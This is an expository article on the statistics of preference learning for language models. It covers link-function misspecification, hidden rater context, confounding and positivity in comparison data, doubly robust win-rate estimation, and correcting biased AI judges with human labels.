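The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic link. Another common choice, the probit, follows from assuming that people judge each score with normally distributed error. Suppose one response beats a plain answer 70% of the time and another beats it 90% of the time.

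| Link | Gap at 70% | Gap at 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.85 | 2.20 | 2.59 |
| Probit | 0.52 | 1.28 | 2.44 |

A developer can adjust $\tau$ to compensate for the difference in overall size, but not for the difference in ratio, which changes the trained policy. If the reference policy gives all three answers equal probability and $\tau=1$, the logistic gaps lead to a policy that gives the best answer 73% of the time. The probit gaps, rescaled to agree at 70%, lead to one that gives it 70% of the time. This error is small, but other pairs of links can differ much more.

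Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons with logistic noise reveal more about a reward than comparisons without noise. If people always chose the better response, their choices would reveal only how the responses rank. When people sometimes choose the worse one, how often they do so indicates how close the two are in reward, but only if one knows how the noise works. All the information about distance therefore depends on the assumed link between rewards and choice probabilities.

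One response is to estimate only which of two options is better, not by how much. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) uses comparisons only to estimate the sign of the difference in value. It needs to assume only that people tend to prefer the option with the higher reward.

### Raters with different values

So far every rater has had the same underlying scores. Now suppose 60% of raters value method A's answers at 1 and B's at 0, while the other 40% value A's at 0 and B's at 10. Each rater picks the answer they value more. A wins 60% of comparisons, but B has the higher mean value, $0.4\times10=4$ compared with $0.6\times1=0.6$ for A.

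If the second group valued B's answers at 1 instead of 10, A would still win 60% of comparisons, but it would also have the higher mean, 0.6 against 0.4. The data are identical in both cases, so comparisons don't identify which method has the higher mean value. Using the mean also assumes that one person's 10 is equal to another's, and choices can't establish that either.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had. With hidden context, no method that learns from comparisons alone can always recover even the order of the mean values, however many comparisons it gets. Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its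 customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need it.

They also work out what ordinary preference learning estimates instead. If developers compare all pairs of responses equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average rate at which a response beats the others. This well-known voting rule has some odd consequences. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers to a question about drug doses in the order brief, detailed, refusal. The other 40% think a brief answer without warnings is worse than none, so they rank them detailed, refusal, brief.

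| Answer | Beats brief | Beats detailed | Beats refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted model ranks the detailed answer first, even though raters prefer the brief one in 60% of comparisons between the two. If developers had left refusals out of the data, the brief answer would have ranked first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on whether the data include a third. Raters who know how answers are ranked can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

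Borda count in effect replaces each rater's value for a response with its percentile among that rater's values for all responses, so a grant that decides whether a student can afford college counts for no more than any other top choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as purely a fault, because a method that gave full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

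If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, the fitted scores still rank responses by mean value. The ranking can go wrong when raters disagree about some responses much more than about others. In one simulation, options run from 0 to 1 and an option's mean value equals its position. Everyone agrees on the value of options below 0.8, but from 0.8 upwards an option's value is either double its position or zero, depending on a coin flip hidden from the model. An option just below 0.8 therefore wins about 90% of its comparisons, while one just above it wins only about 45%. Hadfield-Menell (2023) explained in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the work, that the learned score peaks right before the extra noise begins.

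Their remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities over a set of values. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but a model trained on both halves isn't given the instruction that applied to each comparison. They counted how often a reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also counted how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness.

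| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical distribution, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution, so it penalizes responses on which the two instructions conflict. Predicting a distribution made the results slightly worse on its own, and the improvement came from using the cautious score. These rates are for reward models, and nobody in this experiment trained a chatbot with them.

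The method is more convincing as a way to detect missing information. Under the mean-and-variance version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpful half of the data and 77% for the harmless half, but only 53% for both together. From that drop, a developer could have noticed that something was missing from the data without knowing what it was.

Comparisons don't fully identify the spread of the scores either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number changes no predicted choice. This rescaling doesn't affect the share of explained variation, which is a ratio. The paper solves the problem by also collecting data on whether a single response clears each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose scores are normally distributed, 84% of raters put a response above 0, and 50% put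 it above 1. Then the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1.

Other researchers use only comparisons and add assumptions. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a different way to fit rewards when tastes differ. In simulations, this method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But the two versions of the 60/40 example produce the same comparisons, so no method that uses only comparisons can get the mean right in both. Any guarantee therefore requires assumptions that rule out one version.

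*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines an alignment method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method's policy achieves. For RLHF and DPO, this ratio can have no upper limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs to compare. Because the result concerns worst cases, it doesn't show that typical chatbots are far from the best average, but it does mean that claims about users' average satisfaction need separate evidence.

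### Learning a policy without knowing the link

Econometricians faced the problem of the unknown link decades ago in models of choices between two options. Some of them developed semiparametric methods, which leave part of the model unspecified, in this case the link. Kallus (2025) applies this approach to preference learning in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*.

His estimand is a policy. It is the one with the highest average reward among all policies within a fixed distance of the reference policy. When the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy has the same form as in RLHF, except that the distance budget now determines $\tau$. Solving for the reward, as in DPO, gives

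$$r^*(x,y)=\tau\,h^*(x,y)+\lambda(x),\qquad h^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\lambda(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Put this into the choice model with an unknown increasing link $\Phi^*$, and $\lambda(x)$ cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\Phi^*\big(\tau\,[h^*(x,y_1)-h^*(x,y_0)]\big)=\Psi^*\big(t^*(x,y_0,y_1)\big)$$

Here $t^*$ is the difference in brackets, and $\Psi^*$ is the unknown link with $\tau$ absorbed into it. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number, the index. DPO uses the same index but assumes $\Psi^*$ is logistic.

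When the link is unknown, the data can't distinguish an index from any increasing function of it, because a different link would undo the change. But the policy depends on the relative sizes of the gaps, which such a function can change. Kallus therefore assumes that equal fit implies equal policy. In symbols, if $t^*=m(t_\theta)$ for some non-decreasing function $m$ and some candidate policy $\pi_\theta$, then $h^*=a\,h_\theta+b(x)$ for some $a\ge0$ and some function $b$. The shift $b(x)$ doesn't affect the policy, and the distance budget fixes the scale $a$.

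Kallus shows that this follows, without having to be assumed, if the data contain a rich enough variety of responses, with at least three to a prompt. The gap between the first response and the third is the sum of the gaps between first and second and between second and third. So $m$ must satisfy $m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v)$, and the only non-decreasing functions that do are multiples, $m(u)=au$. Suppose the first response beats the second 70% of the time and the second beats the third 70% of the time. A logistic link predicts that the first beats the third 84.5% of the time, while a probit predicts 85.3%. Even if a researcher knew the 70% rates exactly, telling these predictions apart would take roughly 8,000 comparisons of the first and third responses. Real datasets may therefore provide little evidence about the link, although unlimited data would reveal it.

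Kallus doesn't try to estimate the reward, because preference data can't identify it. Doubling every reward and stretching the link to match leaves every choice rate unchanged. Econometricians usually wanted the reward's parameters, and to identify them they accepted strict conditions that a large neural network would not meet. A developer needs only the policy, and Kallus proves that the policy's error is at most a constant times the error in $h_\theta$ after the best rescaling and shifting. However, $\tau$ no longer has a fixed meaning, so the developer has to choose a distance budget and then adjust the trained policy to meet it on a sample of prompts. For language models, Kallus makes this adjustment only approximately, by mixing the two models' scores for each next token.

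Kallus proposes three ways of finding the policy. One of them, profiled SPO (PSPO), finds the non-decreasing link that best fits the recorded choices for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the best fit. PSPO converges to the right policy, but he doesn't prove how fast, and the function it maximizes can be rough and hard to search.

For each candidate, Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates how often people chose the response $y_1$ at each value of the index, and uses that curve as the link. Errors in the curve affect the policy only through their square, so a rough estimate is often good enough. The method doesn't determine the sign of the index, so the developer sets it afterwards by checking it against the choices.

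Ranking SPO (RSPO) does not estimate the link. If people chose $y_1$ in one comparison and $y_0$ in another, the first should have the higher index, so RSPO looks for the policy that orders as many of these pairs correctly as it can. In one case that Kallus works out, OSPO's error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ and RSPO's like $n^{-1/12}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times as much with RSPO. The practical version of RSPO replaces the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth logistic loss, which the theorem doesn't cover.

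In the first experiment Kallus simulated prompts with 20 features and ten possible responses, trained small networks on 1,000 comparisons, and repeated this 1,000 times. He generated the choices with the link

$$g(u)=\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big)$$

and varied $s$ from 0, where the link is logistic, to 1.5. One way to get such a link is for every rater to add $s$ to the score of whichever response appears first on the screen, with the order random. At $s=1.5$, a gap of 1 gives a choice rate of 56% and a gap of 2 gives 94%. A logistic fit interprets these rates as gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so it takes the second to be more than eleven times the first when it is really twice as large.

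At a divergence budget of 0.2, all the methods did well at $s=0$. DPO's average reward fell as $s$ grew, and so did RSPO's, since its practical version also uses a logistic loss. PSPO's started lower and stayed roughly flat. OSPO did best at every value of $s$.

The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Kallus sampled two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, treated another reward model's scores as the true rewards, and generated choices from them with a similar link. Again the methods performed similarly when the link was logistic, and DPO fell behind as the link became less logistic. But the order among the new methods changed, with RSPO the most stable and OSPO and PSPO noisy. Each run took 100 training steps of four comparisons each. Kallus repeated the experiment four times and tested each policy on 64 of the training prompts. He writes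 that the results should be taken qualitatively.

Both experiments show that a wrong link can hurt DPO and that the new methods can protect against it. Neither measures how far people's choices depart from the logistic link, so they don't show how much developers lose by using DPO now. The theorems also assume that the network can represent the best policy. If it can't, each learner moves toward its own best approximation, and the three may learn different policies.

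The method also doesn't solve the problem of hidden groups. It assumes the same link for every pair of responses, and that link must give 50% when the rewards are equal. In the 60/40 example, B's mean value is 3.4 higher than A's, but people choose B only 40% of the time. No increasing link can give the response with the higher reward less than a 50% chance of being chosen, so the learner would favor A, as DPO does.

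### Who chose the prompt

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask how the comparisons came about, using concepts statisticians apply to medical treatments. The prompt and its two responses correspond to the treatment, and the user's choice corresponds to the outcome. Each user has a potential outcome for every pair of responses, meaning the choice they would make if they saw that pair. The data contain only a few of these choices, and a researcher needs three assumptions to predict the rest.

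- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the user would make on seeing that pair.
- **Unconfoundedness:** given what the dataset records, the pairs that users see are unrelated to their tastes.
- **Positivity:** every kind of user has some chance of seeing every kind of pair.

Under these assumptions the comparisons can identify differences in reward, though still not its level.

The second assumption fails easily, because users often write their own prompts. Suppose beginners prefer a long explanation 80% of the time and experts 30% of the time, whatever the topic. Beginners ask 90% of the basic questions and 10% of the advanced ones. Long answers win 75% of comparisons on basic questions and 35% on advanced ones. A reward model that sees only the text will learn that advanced questions call for short answers, although the difference is caused by who asks them. If equal numbers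 of beginners and experts judged every prompt, long answers would win 55% of the time on both kinds of question.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the estimand. As long as the same people keep asking the same questions, 75% and 35% are the right predictions and the reward model works. It fails when the audience changes, for instance when a company starts selling an expert tool to beginners. Randomly assigning users to judge answers to one another's prompts would remove the confounding, but they might not understand the questions.

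Positivity is hard to satisfy with text, since hardly any response occurs twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead require overlap in the underlying features that affect people's choices. If every accurate response in the data is also long, the choices can't show whether people value accuracy or length. A reward model may learn to reward length and then score a long, false answer above a short, accurate one. The data need to include some responses that are short and accurate and some that are long and false.

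Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF illustrate how ordinary reward models fail when these assumptions don't hold, and how designs that account for the causal structure can be more robust. Such designs help only when the data contain some of the rarer combinations. Where these are missing, developers have to collect them, and the two researchers recommend doing so deliberately.

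### When an unidentified reward is harmless

A machine learning researcher may object that developers release a policy, not a reward. If the policy answers well, why should it matter that a thousand other rewards would have fit the same data? Skalse and colleagues state the condition under which the objection is right. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would produce, in unlimited amounts, and $g(R)$ the result that developers want from it, such as a policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for the true reward $R^*$ and any other reward $R'$,

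$$f(R')=f(R^*)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R')=g(R^*)$$

They checked this condition for agents that act over many steps. Most kinds of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the agent learned the reward. Comparisons without noise are an exception, because an agent that knows only the order of outcomes can't tell which gamble to take. The unknown constant for each prompt in preference learning also meets the condition, and so does the unknown scale in Kallus's method once the developer has set a distance budget.

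The condition can fail when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data, a learned reward can fit perfectly in one environment and take any values wherever a second environment works differently. Their proof needs rewards that depend on what happens after an action, so it doesn't directly apply to a chatbot that gives a single answer. But the reward model trained on experts' advanced questions fails in a similar way when beginners start asking those questions.

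It also fails when someone uses the reward as a measurement, for example to estimate how much better off a company's users are or to decide whether a gain in helpfulness is worth a slower response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that preference optimization "is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation", though it accepts that RLHF can produce useful policies.

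Hidden groups are harder to deal with, because the usual test doesn't expose the problem. In the 60/40 example, a developer who trains on comparisons gets A, tests it against B with the same raters, and sees a win rate of 60%. If the estimand is the win rate, that result is correct, and a random sample of users comparing answers to a random sample of prompts is enough to identify it. If the estimand is the mean value to users, the same result favors the wrong option, and a larger test would only make the developer more confident in it. To find out that the college chatbot is failing low-income students, its developer would have to ask them separately or count how many of them applied for the grant.

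## Estimating the effect with as little error as the data allow

Having a random sample of users compare answers from A and B identifies the win rate, but every comparison costs money, and a developer who trains dozens of versions of a model can't ask people to judge them all. The developer often has a few thousand old comparisons between responses from the reference policy. A statistician would ask how accurately these can predict people's judgments of the new policy's responses, and which calculation gives the most accurate estimate. The methods for answering this come from research on surveys and medical trials, where some outcomes are always missing.

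### Filling in missing answers

Suppose a hospital sends a questionnaire to 1,000 patients, half of them young and half old. Of the young, 90% are satisfied and 80% reply. Of the old, 50% are satisfied and 20% reply. Within each age group, satisfied and dissatisfied patients are equally likely to reply. The true satisfaction rate is 70%, but the rate among the 500 replies is 82%, because 400 of them come from young patients.

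The hospital can fix this by predicting each patient's answer from their age and averaging the predictions. It can also weight the replies, counting each young patient 1.25 times (1/0.8) and each old patient five times (1/0.2). Both give 70%. But predicting fails if the prediction model is wrong, and weighting fails if the reply rates are wrong. In 1994 the biostatisticians Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed estimators that combine the two:

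$$\widehat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\widehat m(x_i)+\frac{R_i}{\widehat e(x_i)}\big(y_i-\widehat m(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\widehat m(x)$ is the predicted answer, $\widehat e(x)$ is the estimated chance of a reply, and $R_i$ is 1 for patients who replied and 0 for the rest. The formula starts from the predictions and adds the weighted prediction errors of the patients who replied.

Suppose the prediction model ignores age and predicts 82% for everyone. Among patients who replied, satisfaction is 8 points higher than predicted for the young and 32 points lower for the old. The correction is $(400\times1.25\times0.08-100\times5\times0.32)/1000=-0.12$, which lowers the estimate from 82% to 70%. If instead the predictions are right but the hospital thinks everyone had a 50% chance of replying, the estimate is still 70%, because the prediction errors average zero in each group whatever the weights.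 If the hospital makes both mistakes, the errors for the young and the old cancel out, the correction is zero, and the estimate stays at 82%. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the truth if either the prediction model or the model of who replies is right, but isn't guaranteed to if both are wrong.

Estimating a treatment effect poses the same problem, because nobody can observe a patient both with and without the drug. The chance of getting the drug takes the place of the chance of a reply. In a randomized trial, researchers know this chance exactly because they set it themselves.

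Double robustness describes what happens with unlimited data. Efficiency is about the error that remains with limited data. For a model with a few unknown parameters, classical theory gives the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have. The hospital would rather not assume such a model. But its problem can't be easier than the same problem inside any small parametric model that contains the truth, so the hardest of these small models sets a floor for the variance. That floor is the semiparametric efficiency bound. For the hospital's average it equals

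$$\frac1n\operatorname{Var}\Big[m(x)+\frac{R}{e(x)}\big(y-m(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $m$ and $e$ are the true versions of the two models. With 1,000 questionnaires, this gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone had replied. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the old patients' replies, which are few and count five times each. The combined estimate reaches the bound in large samples if both fitted models approach the truth fast enough.

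### The win rate from old comparisons

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to preference data to estimate the new policy's win rate over the reference policy, $W(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The reference policy generated both responses in every recorded comparison, so the missing outcomes are people's choices about responses from the new policy. For each prompt $x_i$, the data contain two responses, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$, and a choice $z_i$, which is 1 if the person preferred $y_i^{(1)}$ and 0 otherwise.

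The direct estimate relies on a preference model $\widehat g(x,y,y')$, which predicts the chance that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. It averages the predicted chance that a response from the new policy beats each recorded one:

$$\widehat W_{\mathrm{direct}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)}\;\widehat g\big(x_i,y,y_i^{(a)}\big)$$

The importance-weighted estimate needs no preference model. It gives each response the weight $w=\pi/\widehat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so a response that the new policy would write twice as often counts twice:

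$$\widehat W_{\mathrm{weighted}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\Big[w_i^{(1)}z_i+w_i^{(2)}(1-z_i)\Big]$$

The doubly robust estimate adds the weighted prediction errors to the direct one:

$$\widehat W_{\mathrm{DR}}=\widehat W_{\mathrm{direct}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\Big[w_i^{(1)}-w_i^{(2)}\Big]\Big[z_i-\widehat g\big(x_i,y_i^{(1)},y_i^{(2)}\big)\Big]$$

If people choose the responses that the new policy favors more often than the model predicted, the correction raises the estimate.

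A case with one prompt and two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. The reference policy gives each of them half the time, the new policy gives $a$ 80% of the time, and people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability 0.7. Identical responses tie, so each wins half the time. The true win rate is

$$0.8\,(0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.7)+0.2\,(0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.5)=0.56$$

Suppose the preference model always predicts 0.5, so the direct estimate is 0.50. The weights are $0.8/0.5=1.6$ for $a$ and $0.2/0.5=0.4$ for $b$. Half of the comparisons pit $a$ against $b$, and in those people choose $a$ 20 percentage points more often than predicted. The correction is therefore $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times(1.6-0.4)\times0.2=0.06$, which brings the estimate to the true value of 0.56. If the developer also mistakenly believes that the reference policy gave $a$ 80% of the time, both weights are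 1, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.50.

| Assumed chance that $a$ beats $b$ | Assumed reference policy | Direct estimate | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 / 0.5 (right) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 (right) | 0.8 / 0.2 (wrong) | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.8 / 0.2 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (half as wrong) | 0.67 / 0.33 (half as wrong) | 0.53 | 0.015 | 0.545 |

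In the last row, the error in the preference model and the error in the weights are each half as large as in the row above. The bias falls from 0.06 to 0.015, a quarter of what it was, because it is proportional to the product of the two errors. Xu and colleagues prove this in general. Write $\delta_g$ for the root mean squared error of the preference model and $\delta_\pi$ for that of the ratio $\widehat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the developer fits both models on separate data, the mean squared error of the estimate is

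$$\text{efficiency bound}+O\Big(\frac{\delta_g+\delta_\pi}{n}\Big)+O\big(\delta_g^2\,\delta_\pi^2\big)$$

The last term is the squared bias, which is zero if either model is right. It also becomes negligible if both errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so a developer can use flexible models that converge slowly and still reach the bound. In the two-response case, the bound is about $0.043/n$. The weighted estimate on its own has a variance of $0.086/n$, so it needs about twice as many comparisons for the same precision.

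A developer who generated the responses knows the reference policy, just as the organizers of a randomized trial know each patient's chance of getting the drug. That makes double robustness more useful here than in much of medicine. But public datasets often mix responses from many models, as in the comparison of Flan-T5-XXL with GPT-4, and analysts then have to estimate the policy that produced them.

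The theorem also assumes coverage, meaning the weights can't exceed some fixed limit. This is hard to satisfy for text because the weight of a response is a product over its tokens. If the new policy makes each token just 5% more probable, a response of 100 tokens gets a weight of 131, and a few such responses can dominate the average. As with positivity, weighting can't make up for kinds of response that are missing from the data.

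Xu and colleagues also use this estimate as a training objective, looking for the policy that maximizes the estimated win rate minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, their bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one contains the product of the two errors. Their bound for RLHF contains the full error of the reward model, and their bound for DPO contains the full error in the reference policy. The DPO comparison assumes that the reference policy is meant to describe how the responses in the data were generated, but DPO's derivation works for any starting policy the developer chooses, regardless of where the responses came from. In practice, Xu and colleagues also clip the weights during training, replacing extreme values with a limit, and their theorem doesn't cover that version.

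### The test on film reviews

Xu and colleagues checked the theory on a case where they knew the true value. They fine-tuned a language model on IMDb film reviews, gave it the first five words of a review, and had it write two continuations. In place of a human judge, they used a sentiment classifier to choose the more positive continuation, with Bradley-Terry noise. They then trained a new policy with DPO and measured its win rate over the fine-tuned model by generating continuations for 25,000 prompts. They took the result, 0.681, as the true value.

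They estimated this value from the old comparisons in four ways. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model, and the language model before fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. The mean squared errors for a model with 7 billion parameters were as follows.

| Comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.00039 |
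| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

At 3,000 comparisons, the typical errors (the square roots of these numbers) are 2, 13, 9 and 21 percentage points. Guessing 50% without using the data would be off by 18 points, if 0.681 also holds for this larger model. Having one model right is clearly better than having neither, but 13 points is still a large error for a win rate.

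The errors with a wrong preference model also don't match the theory, which predicts that they should keep shrinking towards zero because the reference policy is right. The error fell by only 1% between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons. The curve $0.014+5/n$ fits the four values well, which suggests a fixed bias of about 12 points. Random predictions give a direct estimate of 50% on average, so the correction should add about 18 points, but it seems to add only about 6.

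Clipping the weights could explain this. Xu and colleagues limited them to 100 when the reference policy was right and to 40 when it was wrong. In the two-response case, a limit of 1.2 would reduce the weight of $a$ from 1.6 to 1.2 and the correction from 0.06 to 0.04, so the estimate would settle at 0.54 however much data was collected. A 50-token continuation exceeds a weight of 100 if the new policy makes each token only 10% more probable. Clipping is also consistent with the continued improvement in the row where only the reference policy is wrong, because the prediction errors average zero when the preference model is right, so clipped weights can't bias the result.

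But other systematic errors in the weights would produce the same pattern, for example if the software drew tokens at a lower temperature than the one used to calculate the weights. Xu and colleagues don't discuss why the error levels off, and they report only one limit for each case. Repeating the simulation with limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 would show whether the bias changes with the limit. The average weight would also help identify the cause, because it should be 1 when the reference policy is right and nothing has been clipped.

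If 3,000 people each made one fresh comparison between a new response and an old one, the mean squared error of the win rate would be at most $0.25/3000$, or 0.00008. That is about a fifth of the lowest error in the table, and the estimate would need neither a preference model nor weights. Even when both models were right, the 3,000 old comparisons gave no more precision than about 640 fresh ones. Reusing old data therefore makes sense mainly when fresh human judgments are unavailable or there are too many policies to test with them.

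### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

New judgments are cheap when an LLM makes them, but LLM judges tend to favor longer answers, the answer they see first, and text like their own. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines many AI labels with a small number of human ones. It traces the idea to survey statisticians of the 1970s, who took a cheap measurement of everyone and corrected it with an accurate measurement of a few.

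Suppose an AI judge picks the longer response in 70% of 100,000 pairs. In another 1,000 pairs, which people also labeled, the judge picks the longer response 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The judge's bias is 12 points, so the corrected estimate of how often people would pick the longer response is $70-12=58\%$. The human labels alone would give 60%, but these 1,000 pairs happened to contain slightly more long responses worth choosing, since the judge picked the longer response 2 points more often in them than in the 100,000.

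How much this helps depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 14% of pairs, the standard error falls from 1.5 points with human labels alone to 1.1, as if the developer had about 1,900 human labels instead of 1,000. If they disagree on 35% of pairs, the standard error rises to 1.8. The correction still removes the bias, but the judge's labels add more noise than they remove, so the developer would do better to ignore them or give them less weight.

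Debiased DPO (DB-DPO) applies the same correction to the training loss. Let $\ell(\pi;z)$ be the DPO loss for one comparison with label $z$, and $\widehat z$ the AI judge's label. With $N$ AI-labeled pairs and $n$ human-labeled pairs, the policy minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(\pi;\widehat z_j)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big[\ell(\pi;\widehat z_i)-\ell(\pi;z_i)\big]$$

The AI judge also labels the human-labeled pairs. The weights $w_i$ adjust for the possibility that other models wrote the responses in those pairs. A second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), does not use the Bradley-Terry model. Its AI judge compares new responses from the policy with responses from the reference policy, and the human labels correct the resulting win rate much as in Xu and colleagues' estimate.

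Xia and colleagues prove that a version of the DIPO estimate reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound when it evaluates a fixed policy, but they say this result doesn't extend to training one. This version needs the judge's exact probabilities, since yes-or-no labels add noise. If people choose a response 70% of the time and the judge also gives it a probability of 70%, labels drawn independently from each still disagree in 42% of cases. The result also requires the judge's error to shrink to zero as the data grow. A judge that always favors long answers doesn't meet that condition, although the estimate can still converge to the truth if the weights are right.

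In the experiments, one fifth of the labels were clean and the rest came from judges that the researchers had biased. These judges agreed with the clean labels only 63 to 67% of the time. No people took part. A stronger sentiment classifier supplied the clean labels for film reviews, and the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue. The win rates below come from the same model that supplied the clean labels.

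| Task | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on clean labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The last column assumes that every label is clean, so it shows what a perfect correction could achieve. DB-DPO closes between 29% and 55% of the gap. Its win rate was also higher than ordinary DPO's when the judge was a GPT model that had no part in the training. The difference was 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue, but the dialogue difference is smaller than the margin of error on either win rate. On summaries, the correction helped roughly as much as tripling the number of clean labels. DB-DPO with 10% clean labels scored 73.4%, and ordinary DPO with 30% scored 72.5%. The two were about equal under the GPT judge.

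The results for DIPO are less consistent. On summaries, it beat its uncorrected counterpart by about 4 points with Haiku as the judge but lost by 0.6 with GPT. A variant called DIPO+ did much better, but Xia and colleagues point out that it also halves the effective penalty for leaving the reference policy. The gain may therefore not come from the human labels.

The main comparisons also lack a model trained only on the clean fifth of the data. The arithmetic above suggests that such a model could be a strong baseline, since the judges disagree with the clean labels a third of the time. The experiments show that correcting AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected, but they don't show that adding AI labels is better than using the clean labels alone.

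### Whether a better estimator matters much

A machine learning researcher might reply that all of this makes only a small difference, and that more data, a better base model or a careful search for the right settings would help more. Several recent studies tested parts of this claim, but none evaluated the estimators of Xu or Xia and their colleagues.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and tested it on school mathematics problems. None was significantly better than plain DPO. Li estimates that the loss function changed results by about 1 percentage point and model size by about 50. The study supports the reply less strongly than these numbers make it seem. The best variant beat DPO by 4 points, a difference that was significant before a strict correction for 19 comparisons, which is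 very hard to pass with five runs per method. Every variant also ran with the same learning rate and penalty. Because mathematics problems have right answers, the study didn't involve the biased judges or disagreeing raters that a better estimator is meant to handle.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods separately in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, and many of the advantages that earlier papers had reported disappeared. Tuning the penalty alone raised one method's win rate on a summary task by 43 percentage points. But one difference remained, so the form of the objective can matter even after fair tuning. With an 8-billion-parameter model, methods that use only the gap between two responses' scores, as DPO does, won 19 to 21.5% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while methods that push each score up or down separately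 won 13.5 to 17.3%.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence for tuning in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained models with many combinations of learning rate and penalty strength. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination beat the worst by 295 Elo points, equivalent to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training. On the same scale, DB-DPO's gains over ordinary DPO are 19 to 51 points. The tasks and models differ, and no sensible developer would pick the worst settings, so the real benefit of tuning is smaller than 295 points. It is still easily large enough to hide or mimic the benefit of a better estimator. For example, Xu and colleagues report that their trained models usually beat DPO, but they ran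 DPO with default settings.

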